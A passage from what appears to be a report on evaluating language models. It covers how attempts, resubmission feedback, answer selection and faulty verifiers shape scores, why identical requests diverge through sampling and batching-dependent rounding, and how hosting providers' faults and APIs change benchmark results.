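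The best division can also lie between one long session and many short ones. Liu and colleagues gave the model Kimi K2.7 100 million tokens for a puzzle about packing shapes tightly. Three sessions of equal length beat one long session by 264 Elo points, or about 4.6 wins per loss, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points, or about 7.7 wins per loss. They recommend stopping each session once its gains drop below those of independent sampling, which happened at 38 million tokens on this puzzle. They say the rule predicts three sessions, but as written it rounds 100/38 = 2.6 down to two. On a second benchmark, a division chosen this way also beat both extremes.

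This may be because an agent commits early to an approach and then only refines it, so a new session is its best chance of finding a better idea. However, the crossing point on a curve averaged over a whole benchmark did not match the puzzle's. To use the rule, an evaluator has to measure the curve for each task first, which may use more of the budget than the better division saves.

### Submitting again within an attempt

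If the scaffold allows it, a model can also submit another answer within the same attempt. The next table compares the attempts with and without oracle feedback in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. It shows how many points the models gained after their first submission when any correct submission counted. The last two columns show how many submissions it took to reach 90% of that gain.

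| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Submissions without feedback | Submissions with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | +9.3 | +25.2 | 12 | 13 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +12.7 | +16.0 | 4 | 3 |
| HealthBench | +12.7 | +15.7 | 3 | 3 |
| TerminalBench | +8.4 | +12.4 | 14 | 5 |
| FrontierMath | +5.3 | +7.5 | 3 | 3 |

Resubmission helped on every benchmark, but feedback had a statistically clear extra effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On both, successful attempts with feedback took slightly more submissions than those without it. Feedback seems to have kept models searching when they would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

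Whether an evaluation should include this help depends on whether people would have it in practice. A programmer can run the code, a mathematician can use a proof checker, and an attacker can see whether a stolen password works, so it is realistic to tell a model whether it has succeeded at these tasks. But someone who asks a hard question like those in Humanity's Last Exam usually has no answer key. The 25.2 points measure how well a model searches when someone with the key checks every guess.

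Feedback can even give the answer away. Telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is incorrect reveals the correct one. On a question with five options, a model that guesses at random and rules out each wrong answer has a 60% chance of being right within three guesses. The researchers removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason.

Programming tasks fall in between. The person who reported the calendar bug from the first section can check a few dates but doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests. Telling the model that the hidden tests failed reveals that a bug remains in a case the user might never have tried. A more realistic scaffold would let the model run the tests a user would have and keep the hidden ones for the final grade.

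Scoring credited the best submission, which helped even the attempts without feedback somewhat. Counting only the first or last submission lowered most scores. The researchers report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models that reached a correct answer kept it, but this can be true only of the last submission, because the first scored 12.7 points below the best. The comparison between one and ten attempts came out the same under all three scoring rules. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

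### Coverage without a way to choose

Selection matters even more with thousands of attempts. A user who asks a model the same mathematics question 10,000 times can use only one of the answers, so high coverage does not help if the user cannot recognise a correct one.

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of choosing an answer on GSM8K and MATH, the two of their benchmarks without an automatic verifier. They took the most common final answer, the answer scored highest by a reward model (a model trained to score the quality of answers), or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. All three methods barely improved beyond about 100 attempts. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where coverage reached 98.4%, the most that any method improved between 100 and 10,000 attempts was from 40.5% to 41.4%. So on more than half the problems, the model had produced a correct answer that the method did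 not select.

Majority voting stops improving because extra attempts identify the model's most common answer more reliably but don't make that answer more likely to be right. If a model gives the correct answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, a vote over ten attempts may occasionally pick the correct answer by luck, but a vote over 10,000 will almost certainly pick the wrong one. As attempts increase, the score approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct.

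Selection by reward model depends on how good the reward model is. Brown and colleagues tested only one, from 2024, so a newer one might do better. Using several judges does not reliably fix this, because their mistakes overlap. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of the wrong answers on one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

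Taking a majority vote among judges can make selection worse. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct and a single judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30) = 73% are correct. If a panel voting by majority accepts 88% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, only 0.88/(0.88 + 0.40) = 69% of the accepted answers are correct, because the panel raised correct acceptances by a tenth but false acceptances by a third. Iyengar proves that extra judge calls lower the best achievable accuracy on a task exactly when false acceptances grow by a larger factor than correct ones. Real judges met this condition on a set of mathematics problems but not on a set of graduate-level science questions.

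### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

When the answers are programs, a system can choose among them by running tests on each one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that this works only as far as the tests can be trusted. A system that keeps trying until a program passes may well stop at a false positive, a wrong program that the tests accept, and more compute does not make that less likely.

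Let *p* be the probability that one attempt is correct, and suppose the verifier accepts every correct answer and a share *f* of wrong ones. Each attempt then ends in one of three ways. It yields a correct answer that the verifier accepts with probability *p*, a wrong answer that it accepts with probability (1 − *p*)*f*, or a rejection. Rejections only lead to another attempt, so with unlimited retries the probability that the final answer is correct is

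*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = *f* = 0.02, this is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02) = 0.505. The model produces 49 wrong answers for every correct one, so even a verifier that rejects 98% of wrong answers accepts about one of the 49.

Iyengar gives the corresponding formula for a limited number of attempts. If the system makes *N* attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, it is right with probability

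(*p*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*N*</sup>), where *s* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

| Attempts | A correct answer exists (coverage) | The verifier accepts something | The submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 33.2% | 16.8% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 98.2% | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | practically 100% | 50.5% |

The faulty verifier lowers the score relative to coverage by only 1.5 points with ten attempts, but by almost 50 points with 1,000. An evaluator who graded the system with the same verifier would get the figures in the third column and report 98% after 100 attempts, twice the true figure.

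The limit depends on both *p* and *f*. If *f* falls to 0.002, the limit rises to 91%. If *f* stays at 0.02 but a stronger model has *p* = 0.6, it is 99%. Without a verifier, that stronger model is right 60% of the time on one attempt, which the weak model with *p* = 0.02 cannot match with any number of attempts, because its limit at *f* = 0.02 is 50.5%. Rejecting correct answers lowers the limit further when the verifier also accepts some wrong ones. If the verifier in the example rejected half the correct answers, the limit would drop from 50.5% to 34%. With a proof checker, which accepts no wrong proofs, such rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. Brown and colleagues found known correct solutions that failed the tests for 35 of 122 competitive programming problems.

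Stroebl and colleagues measured the effect on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and much larger test suites to decide whether a program was correct. One task asks for the positive numbers in a list. One wrong solution also rounded the numbers down to integers, but passed because the original tests contained only integers. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

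False positives also become more common as attempts continue, because the tasks still without an accepted answer are mostly hard ones, which the model usually gets wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with an example using values based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time. The verifier accepts a quarter of wrong answers. Of the answers accepted on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. This rises to 42% on the second attempt, 58% on the third and eventually 63%. From the third attempt on, a system that stops at the first accepted answer is therefore more likely to add a wrong answer than a correct one.

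Retrying can therefore do net harm when wrong answers have serious consequences. In the experiments, if a false positive did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models tested, even with free compute. This limit applies to someone who has to use the answer, not to an evaluator estimating coverage with a reliable grader.

The mathematical limit applies in any field, but these experiments cover only short programs written by models from 2024 and earlier and checked with human-written tests. Much of the effect also came from tasks with poor tests and would disappear if those tests were better.

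Later work supports the main points. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers to mathematics problems and found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts to get an answer accepted. Language-model judges underestimated the problem. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a wrong program that passed all of a benchmark's tests and failed only on an input generated to expose it.

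Iyengar repeated the analysis on three programming benchmarks and reports that *f* rises with a model's ability, meaning that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass the tests. He presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, although their main result concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls with ability. The two results can both be true. For example, 17% of accepted programs are wrong for a weak model with *p* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, compared with 4% for a strong model with *p* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.15. But an evaluator who measures *f* with one model cannot assume that the value holds for another.

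Iyengar also offers a way to divide a budget. An evaluator makes a few attempts at a sample of tasks with known answers, estimates *p* and the verifier's error rates, and uses the formula to compare different numbers of attempts, models and judge calls. On public data, this method came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight, while every fixed rule tested, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case.

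### Rules to set before the first attempt

The same logs can produce very different scores under different scoring rules. In an invented example, a model makes three attempts at a problem whose answer is 15. It submits 12, then 15, then 12 again in the first attempt, only 12 in the second, and only 15 in the third. If only the first or only the last submission in each attempt counts, one attempt in three succeeds. If any correct submission counts, two in three do. Pass@3 is 100%, but a majority vote over the final answers picks 12 and scores zero.

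An evaluator who chooses among these rules after seeing the results can choose the score. A second evaluator who doesn't know the rules cannot reproduce it. The first one should therefore decide on the following in advance and publish it with the result:

- the number of attempts per task, and whether the token budget applies to each attempt or to all of them together;
- the number of submissions the model may make in each attempt, and anything else that ends an attempt early, such as a check for repeated answers;
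- the feedback after each submission (none, right or wrong, or a partial score), and whether a real user or attacker would have it;
- the method for choosing between attempts, including the prompt and version of any judge model, or a statement that any correct attempt counts;
- the submission that counts within an attempt: the first, the last or the best.

If the logs contain every submission, a second evaluator can try different versions of the last two rules without running the model again. Feedback and submission limits affect what the model does next, so testing different ones usually requires new attempts.

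## Why identical requests give different answers

Two evaluators who agree on all these rules can send a model the same prompt and still get different answers. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the software that runs the model picks tokens at random. The rest comes from rounding in the server's arithmetic and remains even when the evaluator turns off random selection.

### Temperature, top-p and seeds

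Two settings besides temperature affect the random draw by excluding unlikely tokens beforehand. Top-k keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than *p*. If four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, a top-p of 0.9 keeps the first three, and the software rescales their probabilities to 52.6%, 31.6% and 15.8%.

A seed is the starting value for the pseudo-random number generator used for these draws. The same seed always produces the same series of numbers, so it reproduces the same text as long as the token probabilities are exactly the same. Suppose token A has a probability of 60% and token B has 40%, and the software picks A whenever the generator's number is below 0.6. If the number is 0.599, it picks A. But if rounding lowers A's probability to 59.8%, the cutoff drops to 0.598, so the same seed produces B,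 and everything after that token may differ.

The random draw that picks each token can also depend on other requests in the batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix in SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. SGLang computes random noise from each request's own seed, adds it to the tokens' raw scores and picks the token with the highest total. In deterministic mode, the same prompt and seed then give the same text at any temperature.

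*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's hosted API had a seed setting, but that OpenAI promised only "mostly consistent" output. According to the paper, the API also returned a "system fingerprint" to help users notice changes on OpenAI's side. A seed doesn't control which hardware handles a request or whether the provider has updated the model since the previous one.

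Some reasoning models no longer accept these settings. The aggregator OpenRouter ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, so an evaluator who asks for temperature zero will get an answer at some other temperature. The model also sets its own amount of reasoning, and the user can choose only an effort level. OpenRouter ignores a request for a fixed number of reasoning tokens, whereas Amazon's cloud service returns an error, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. The error is more useful because the evaluator learns from it that the setting did not apply.

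Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting for Claude 4.6 and newer models, and users had to set the effort level through a different field. An evaluator who ran the same script before and after that date could have tested the same model at two effort levels.

### Why the order of addition matters

Identical requests can produce different outputs even at temperature zero, a setting called greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. The tokens' scores come from very long sums, and computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the scores.

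Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps 7 binary digits after the leading 1. The next number above 1 that BF16 can represent is 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 to that gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1 after rounding, and adding 0.0027 gives 1 again. In FP32, a 32-bit format that keeps 23 binary digits after the leading 1, both orders give the same result in this example, though FP32 also has rounding errors.

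Longer sums have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a list of eight numbers that add up to exactly zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals, all tiny but almost none zero.

### From other users' traffic to a different text

Thinking Machines Lab describes thread scheduling as a common but incomplete explanation for the changing order, and quotes Yuan and colleagues as an example. In this explanation, parallel threads on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, add their results in whatever order they finish, so the same calculation would vary from run to run. But 1,000 repetitions of one large matrix multiplication on a GPU gave exactly the same numbers, and a language model normally uses no operation in which the finishing order matters.

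Thinking Machines Lab traces most of the variation to batching. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the method used by the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the GPU. With a large batch, each GPU core can add up all the numbers for one request on its own. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the kernel might split a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and then add the five results. This changes the order of addition and sometimes the last digits of the result.

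The server would produce the same output if it received exactly the same set of requests, but a user controls only one of them. The output can also depend on how much of a prompt the server has cached and how it splits a long prompt, because both can change the order of its calculations. This affects agents because they resend their history at every turn.

A last-digit difference matters only when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which two runs on the same question produced identical text until they reached such a near-tie. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The probabilities changed by several percentage points, but the gap between the raw scores changed by only about 0.125, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

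Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often batching changes a model's most likely token. They ran a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, in FP16 (a 16-bit number format) on the same text, both alone and in a batch of 32. The most likely token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4% of positions where the two highest scores were less than 0.05 apart. When they ran the text alone twice, nothing changed.

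To see how flips affect a whole text, Thinking Machines Lab asked a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

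In a more recent test, Verma (2026, *Inference for Reasoning Models*) sent Qwen3-8B one prompt by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and in a mixed batch of 128. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the whole test five times, all the texts agreed. The test shows that changing the batch can alter the text, but not how often it does.

Verma found more variation in gpt-oss-20b, which gave an average of 3.8 different texts across the batches. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tiny difference could have a larger effect by sending a token to a different sub-network, but Verma did not record which sub-networks the tokens went through, and the models also differed in other ways.

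Testing a server with prompts of only one length can make it wrongly appear deterministic. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching changed the gap between the top two scores at about half of all positions in 256-token texts but at none in 512-token texts. The kernels happened to add in the same order at 512 tokens.

### Effects on accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues measured how benchmark scores vary across 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran four models on each setup with greedy decoding. The table shows standard deviations across these setups. The first two models are reasoning models. AIME'24 has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500 has 500 mostly easier ones.

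| Model | AIME'24 score, BF16 | AIME'24 score, FP32 | MATH500 score, BF16 | Answer length on AIME'24, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 1.0 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 1.6 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 points | 0 | 0.8 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 points | 0 | 0.9 points | 119 tokens |

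The paper's abstract describes the largest figure as "up to 9% variation in accuracy". This figure is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst setups must have been larger. If a coin toss decided each of the 30 AIME problems, the standard deviation in accuracy would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The accuracy of a greedy run of this model on one setup was therefore about as unpredictable as the result of 30 coin tosses, although 12 setups give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

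Precision made the biggest difference. With the Qwen-based reasoning model on MATH500, more than 90% of answers diverged at some point between setups in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. FP16, which has 10 binary digits, usually fell in between. This fits measurements by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, who found that the smallest rounding differences were 8 times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 times as large in FP16 as in FP32. These ratios are 2<sup>3</sup> and 2<sup>13</sup>, as expected from the number of binary digits in each format.

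The effect of batch size is less clear. Yuan and colleagues saw more variation in token probabilities with four GPUs than with two, and with smaller batches than with larger ones. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that the typical disturbance changed in size by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. They used a much smaller model on a single GPU, so the results do not necessarily conflict. Still, evaluators should not count on large batches to make output more stable.

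The choice of software has a similar effect. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 grade-school mathematics problems with two widely used sets of kernels for attention, the step that relates each token to earlier ones. Switching kernels changed the text of 55% of the answers, while rerunning with the same kernels changed fewer than 1%. The model scored 90.2% with one set and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six problems.

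### Long attempts and averages

If each token has a probability *f* of flipping, the chance that a text of *n* tokens contains no flip is (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 197 flips in roughly 30,000 tokens of mathematics answers, or 0.65%. At that rate, the formula predicts that 54% of answers of average length (119 tokens) will diverge, and they measured 53.8%. For 1,000-token answers, it predicts that more than 99.8% will diverge. Even at 0.3%, the low end of the range they cite for other models, 95% of 1,000-token texts would diverge. Reasoning models often write tens of thousands of tokens, so it is unrealistic to expect the same text twice without special measures.

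Most flips are harmless, such as a change from "know" to "have". But each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a flip can lead the model to try a different method. A flip can also make an agent delete a file instead of renaming it, so that later commands run in a different environment. When the length of an answer varies by thousands of tokens, the batch can determine whether the model finishes within its budget.

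These differences average out over many tasks if a flip is as likely to turn a failure into a success as the reverse. The standard deviation of the score is then

(1/*n*) √( Σ *p<sub>i</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) ),

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of reruns in which the model solves task *i*. Tasks that it always or never solves add nothing. On MATH500, the 1.0-point standard deviation of the Qwen-based reasoning model is what we would expect if about a fifth of the problems were coin tosses and the rest had fixed outcomes. The same model varied nine times as much on AIME'24 because the benchmark has far fewer problems and more of them were close calls.

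With a single long task, such as the simulated network attack The Last Ones, the evaluator can't average over tasks and has to average over attempts instead. Neither kind of averaging removes an error that pushes every run in the same direction, such as one caused by a fault in the provider's software or by heavy quantization.

### What the remedies cost

Evaluators who run the model on their own servers can do all the arithmetic in FP32. Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

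Another option is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's texts about Feynman were identical. These kernels are slower, however. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B, the standard version of vLLM, another open-source serving program, generated 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds. Improving the attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than the standard version.

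LMSYS reduced the average slowdown from deterministic inference in SGLang to 34% with its two faster attention kernels. In 50 trials with Qwen3-8B, the normal mode produced up to 18 different texts for the same prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. As of September 2025, the deterministic mode did not support mixture-of-experts models and needed further changes to split a model across more than two GPUs. vLLM has since added its own batch-invariant inference, which vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* builds on.

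Batch-invariant kernels do not guarantee the same text across GPU types or software versions. FP32 is the better choice for two evaluators with different machines, since Yuan and colleagues found that it produced almost no divergence between their 12 setups.

Dedicated hardware removes other users' traffic, but an evaluator who runs 200 tasks at once still creates batches whose size changes as attempts finish. Sending one request at a time would avoid this but would leave most of the GPU idle.

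Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to change the model instead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with an extra penalty whenever the gap between the top two scores was smaller than a margin *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − (*z*<sub>1</sub> − *z*<sub>2</sub>)),

where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the two highest scores. They set *m* to twice the disturbance that 99.9% of positions stay below. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced flips by 35% and the share of diverging answers from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. A smaller margin cost only 1.3 points, but it removed just 10% of the flips. Flips still occurred at gaps as large as before, so the method makes them rarer without ruling them out. They trained only models of about half a billion parameters or fewer. A developer might accept this trade-off, but an evaluator can't use it, because fine-tuning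 changes the model under test.

The last remedy is to accept the variation and average over repeated runs. Yuan and colleagues tested this with the Qwen-based reasoning model on AIME'24, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. In BF16, the model's average score varied between setups by 1.7 points with 16 runs per setup and by 0.4 points with 64. With 64 runs, the score varied more in FP32 than in BF16, by 0.7 points, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the small number of problems. Ordinary sampling error would produce differences of this size, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether precision still matters after that much averaging.

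| Remedy | Extra cost | Effect | Available through someone else's API |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 arithmetic | about twice the memory and time | nearly identical text, even on different GPUs | no |
| Batch-invariant kernels | 34% more time on average in SGLang, 62% in the improved vLLM version | identical text on the same setup | only if the provider uses them |
| Dedicated hardware | idle capacity | no interference from other users | only by arrangement |
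| Averaging over *n* runs | *n* times the computation | random error smaller by a factor of √*n* | yes |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so it could in principle have used any of these methods. For the American models it reached through commercial APIs, averaging was the only one it could use without the provider's help.

Averaging is also the only remedy that improves the estimate of what a model can do. On a deterministic server, 100 greedy runs of a task produce the same text 100 times, so they are no more informative than one run. If the model would succeed in 60% of attempts under slightly different conditions, the evaluator sees either 100% or 0%. Joshi and colleagues argue that deterministic inference therefore hides both abilities and rare dangerous outputs. They prefer stable frequencies of success and failure to identical text. Using a different seed for each attempt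 avoids much of this problem, because the attempts vary but anyone with the same setup can replay each one.

Thinking Machines Lab warns against dismissing small numerical differences as harmless, because they may hide bugs. If an evaluator updates the scaffold and reruns an old task with the same seed on a deterministic server, any difference in the output comes from the update. On a shared API, the difference could just as well come from how the server batched the request.

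## How providers and test machines change the score

A host that cuts off long answers lowers the score, and repeating the test does not correct the error. When several companies host the same downloadable model, an evaluator can look for such faults by sending them all the same questions.

### One model on many hosts

Epoch AI compared providers using five open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Z.ai's GLM-4.6, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and two versions of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. It ran each model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs for each. It tested gpt-oss-120b at low, medium and high reasoning effort. The software retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. OpenRouter paid for the requests that went through its platform, but Epoch AI says it kept full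 editorial control.

Every model's score differed between providers, but some models varied more than others. Providers served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Epoch AI attributes this to bugs that providers fix in the weeks after a release, when evaluators most want to test the model. Epoch AI found the following faults.

| Fault | Where it occurred | What the evaluator's logs would show |
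|---|---|---|
| The host turns requests away because too many have arrived (a rate limit) | mainly six hosts, especially with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | error messages |
| The answer is empty or stops early | AtlasCloud, Mancer, and Fireworks through OpenRouter | short answers with most of the allowance unused |
| The host's output limit is lower than advertised | SiliconFlow and Cerebras, among others | many answers that end at the same length |
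| The answer takes more than 10 minutes | a few requests | timeout errors |
| The model repeats itself until it reaches the limit | rare | the same passage over and over |
| The reasoning-effort setting never reaches the model | gpt-oss-120b on Amazon Bedrock through OpenRouter | the same performance at all three levels |

Epoch AI excluded Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras because their stated token limits were too low for the test. On these questions, gpt-oss-120b needs room for more than 32,000 tokens per answer.

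Failed requests and worse answers can produce the same score. If a share *e* of the questions ends in an error and the model answers a share *a* of the rest correctly, the score is (1 − *e*)*a*. A host with 10% errors and 80% accuracy scores 72%, as does a host with no errors and 72% accuracy, but only the second has made the model's answers worse. Epoch AI says that rate limits lowered some hosts' scores substantially, but not how much of the spread came from each cause. It has published the data, so others could separate the two.

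Epoch AI follows a stricter rule for its public results and normally reports a score only once no errors remain. This rule would remove most of the differences caused by rate limits and timeouts. Truncated answers and ignored settings might still affect the score, because the host returns what looks like a normal reply.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. At a score of 80%, the average of four runs has a standard error of up to 1.4 points from random sampling alone, so two equally good hosts could differ by almost 4 points. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss-120b at high effort, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant.

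Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, found much larger differences in August 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison reported in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025). The model was again gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort, and the test was the 30 mathematics problems of the 2025 AIME. Each figure is the median of 32 runs.

| Provider | Mid-August 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
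|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Deepinfra, Fireworks, Nebius, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points, so Amazon's decline is a single problem. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure scored low because it had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. The 80% was a fair score for medium effort, but Artificial Analysis had not chosen that setting. Willison had no explanation for Amazon's result. Epoch AI's later finding about Amazon Bedrock could explain it, but Epoch AI had accessed Bedrock through OpenRouter, and the setting may have been lost before it reached Bedrock.

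Cerebras was among the best hosts on the mathematics problems, but its output limit was too low for the same model on Epoch AI's science questions. An evaluator who has checked a host on one benchmark therefore needs to check its limits again before using it for another benchmark.

### Causes inside the server

Quantization rounds each weight in the model to the nearest value on a coarser scale. In the simplest version, the scale for weights between −1 and 1 has 2<sup>*b*</sup> evenly spaced values, where *b* is the number of bits. With 8 bits, the values are about 0.008 apart and a weight of 0.300 becomes 0.302. With 4 bits, they are about 0.133 apart and the same weight becomes 0.333. These errors are the same in every run, unlike the rounding differences that come from batching.

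Hosts accept the errors because memory is expensive. The weights of a model with 235 billion parameters take up 470 GB at 16 bits, 235 GB at 8 bits and 118 GB at 4 bits. An Nvidia H200, a GPU common in data centres, has 141 GB of memory. The weights therefore need four of these GPUs at 16 bits, two at 8 bits and one at 4 bits, not counting the memory for users' requests.

The provider comparisons show little about how much ordinary quantization reduces accuracy. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed models and claims that they keep the original accuracy. Willison thinks the compression helps explain CompactifAI's 36.7% score, but this is an extreme case. CAISI compared its 8-bit copy of GLM-5.2 with the scores from the developer, Z.ai, but the standard error on GPQA-Diamond was 2 points, so the comparison could easily have missed a loss of two or three points. It also measures the loss from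 quantization only if Z.ai used the unquantized model for its own scores.

Two hosts running a model at the same precision can still get different scores because of their inference software, the program that loads the weights and generates the text. Willison believes most of the hosts that scored 93.3% were running the latest vLLM. Epoch AI lists other possible causes, including privately modified versions of such programs and bugs in the developer's reference code. The way a host splits a model across GPUs also has a small but measurable effect. Azure's score rose by 13 points within days because of a software fix, and a customer sending identical requests before and after would have had no direct sign of the change.

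The host's chat template has to match the one the developer used in training. If it is outdated, the model may receive its instructions in an unfamiliar form. Epoch AI names outdated templates as a cause of low scores but does not quantify the effect. The evaluator's own prompt template also affects scores. For its three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level in a fixed layout. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. All five models in CAISI's comparison scored within 4 points of each other on each benchmark, so the wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Some points may have been lost because the grader could not recognise the form of a correct answer.

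Agents also depend on the host to process their tool calls. To use a tool, a model writes the request as text in a format it learned in training, and the host's software converts that text into a structured command for the scaffold. If the software misreads the format, the command may arrive garbled or as ordinary text, and the scaffold runs nothing. Even if the host mishandles only 1% of tool calls, an attempt with 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one failure. Willison describes such faults as hard to diagnose. OpenAI now publishes a compatibility test with gpt-oss that lets hosts check their handling of tool calls.

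### What the API carries from one turn to the next

Most hosts offer an API modelled on OpenAI's Chat Completions, so an evaluator can use one scaffold for nearly every model. Developers also offer their own APIs with additional features, and Epoch AI cites two developers' own figures for how much these change scores. OpenAI reports an improvement of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, from using its newer Responses API. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on *τ-bench*. Both companies benefit if customers choose the API that gives the higher score. A 23-point difference would be larger than the effect of changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI puts at up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

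The API matters so much for some models because it determines whether they have access to their earlier reasoning. A reasoning model writes private reasoning before each action, and the API may or may not let the scaffold pass it back in the next request. The effect can be large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions, where players have to work out the rules and the goal themselves. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with a human baseline.

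OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on the benchmark's public games under two setups. The first was the official harness from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI then reran the games with its Responses API, kept the reasoning, and replaced the deletions with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while output tokens fell to about a sixth. OpenAI gives no separate score for each change.

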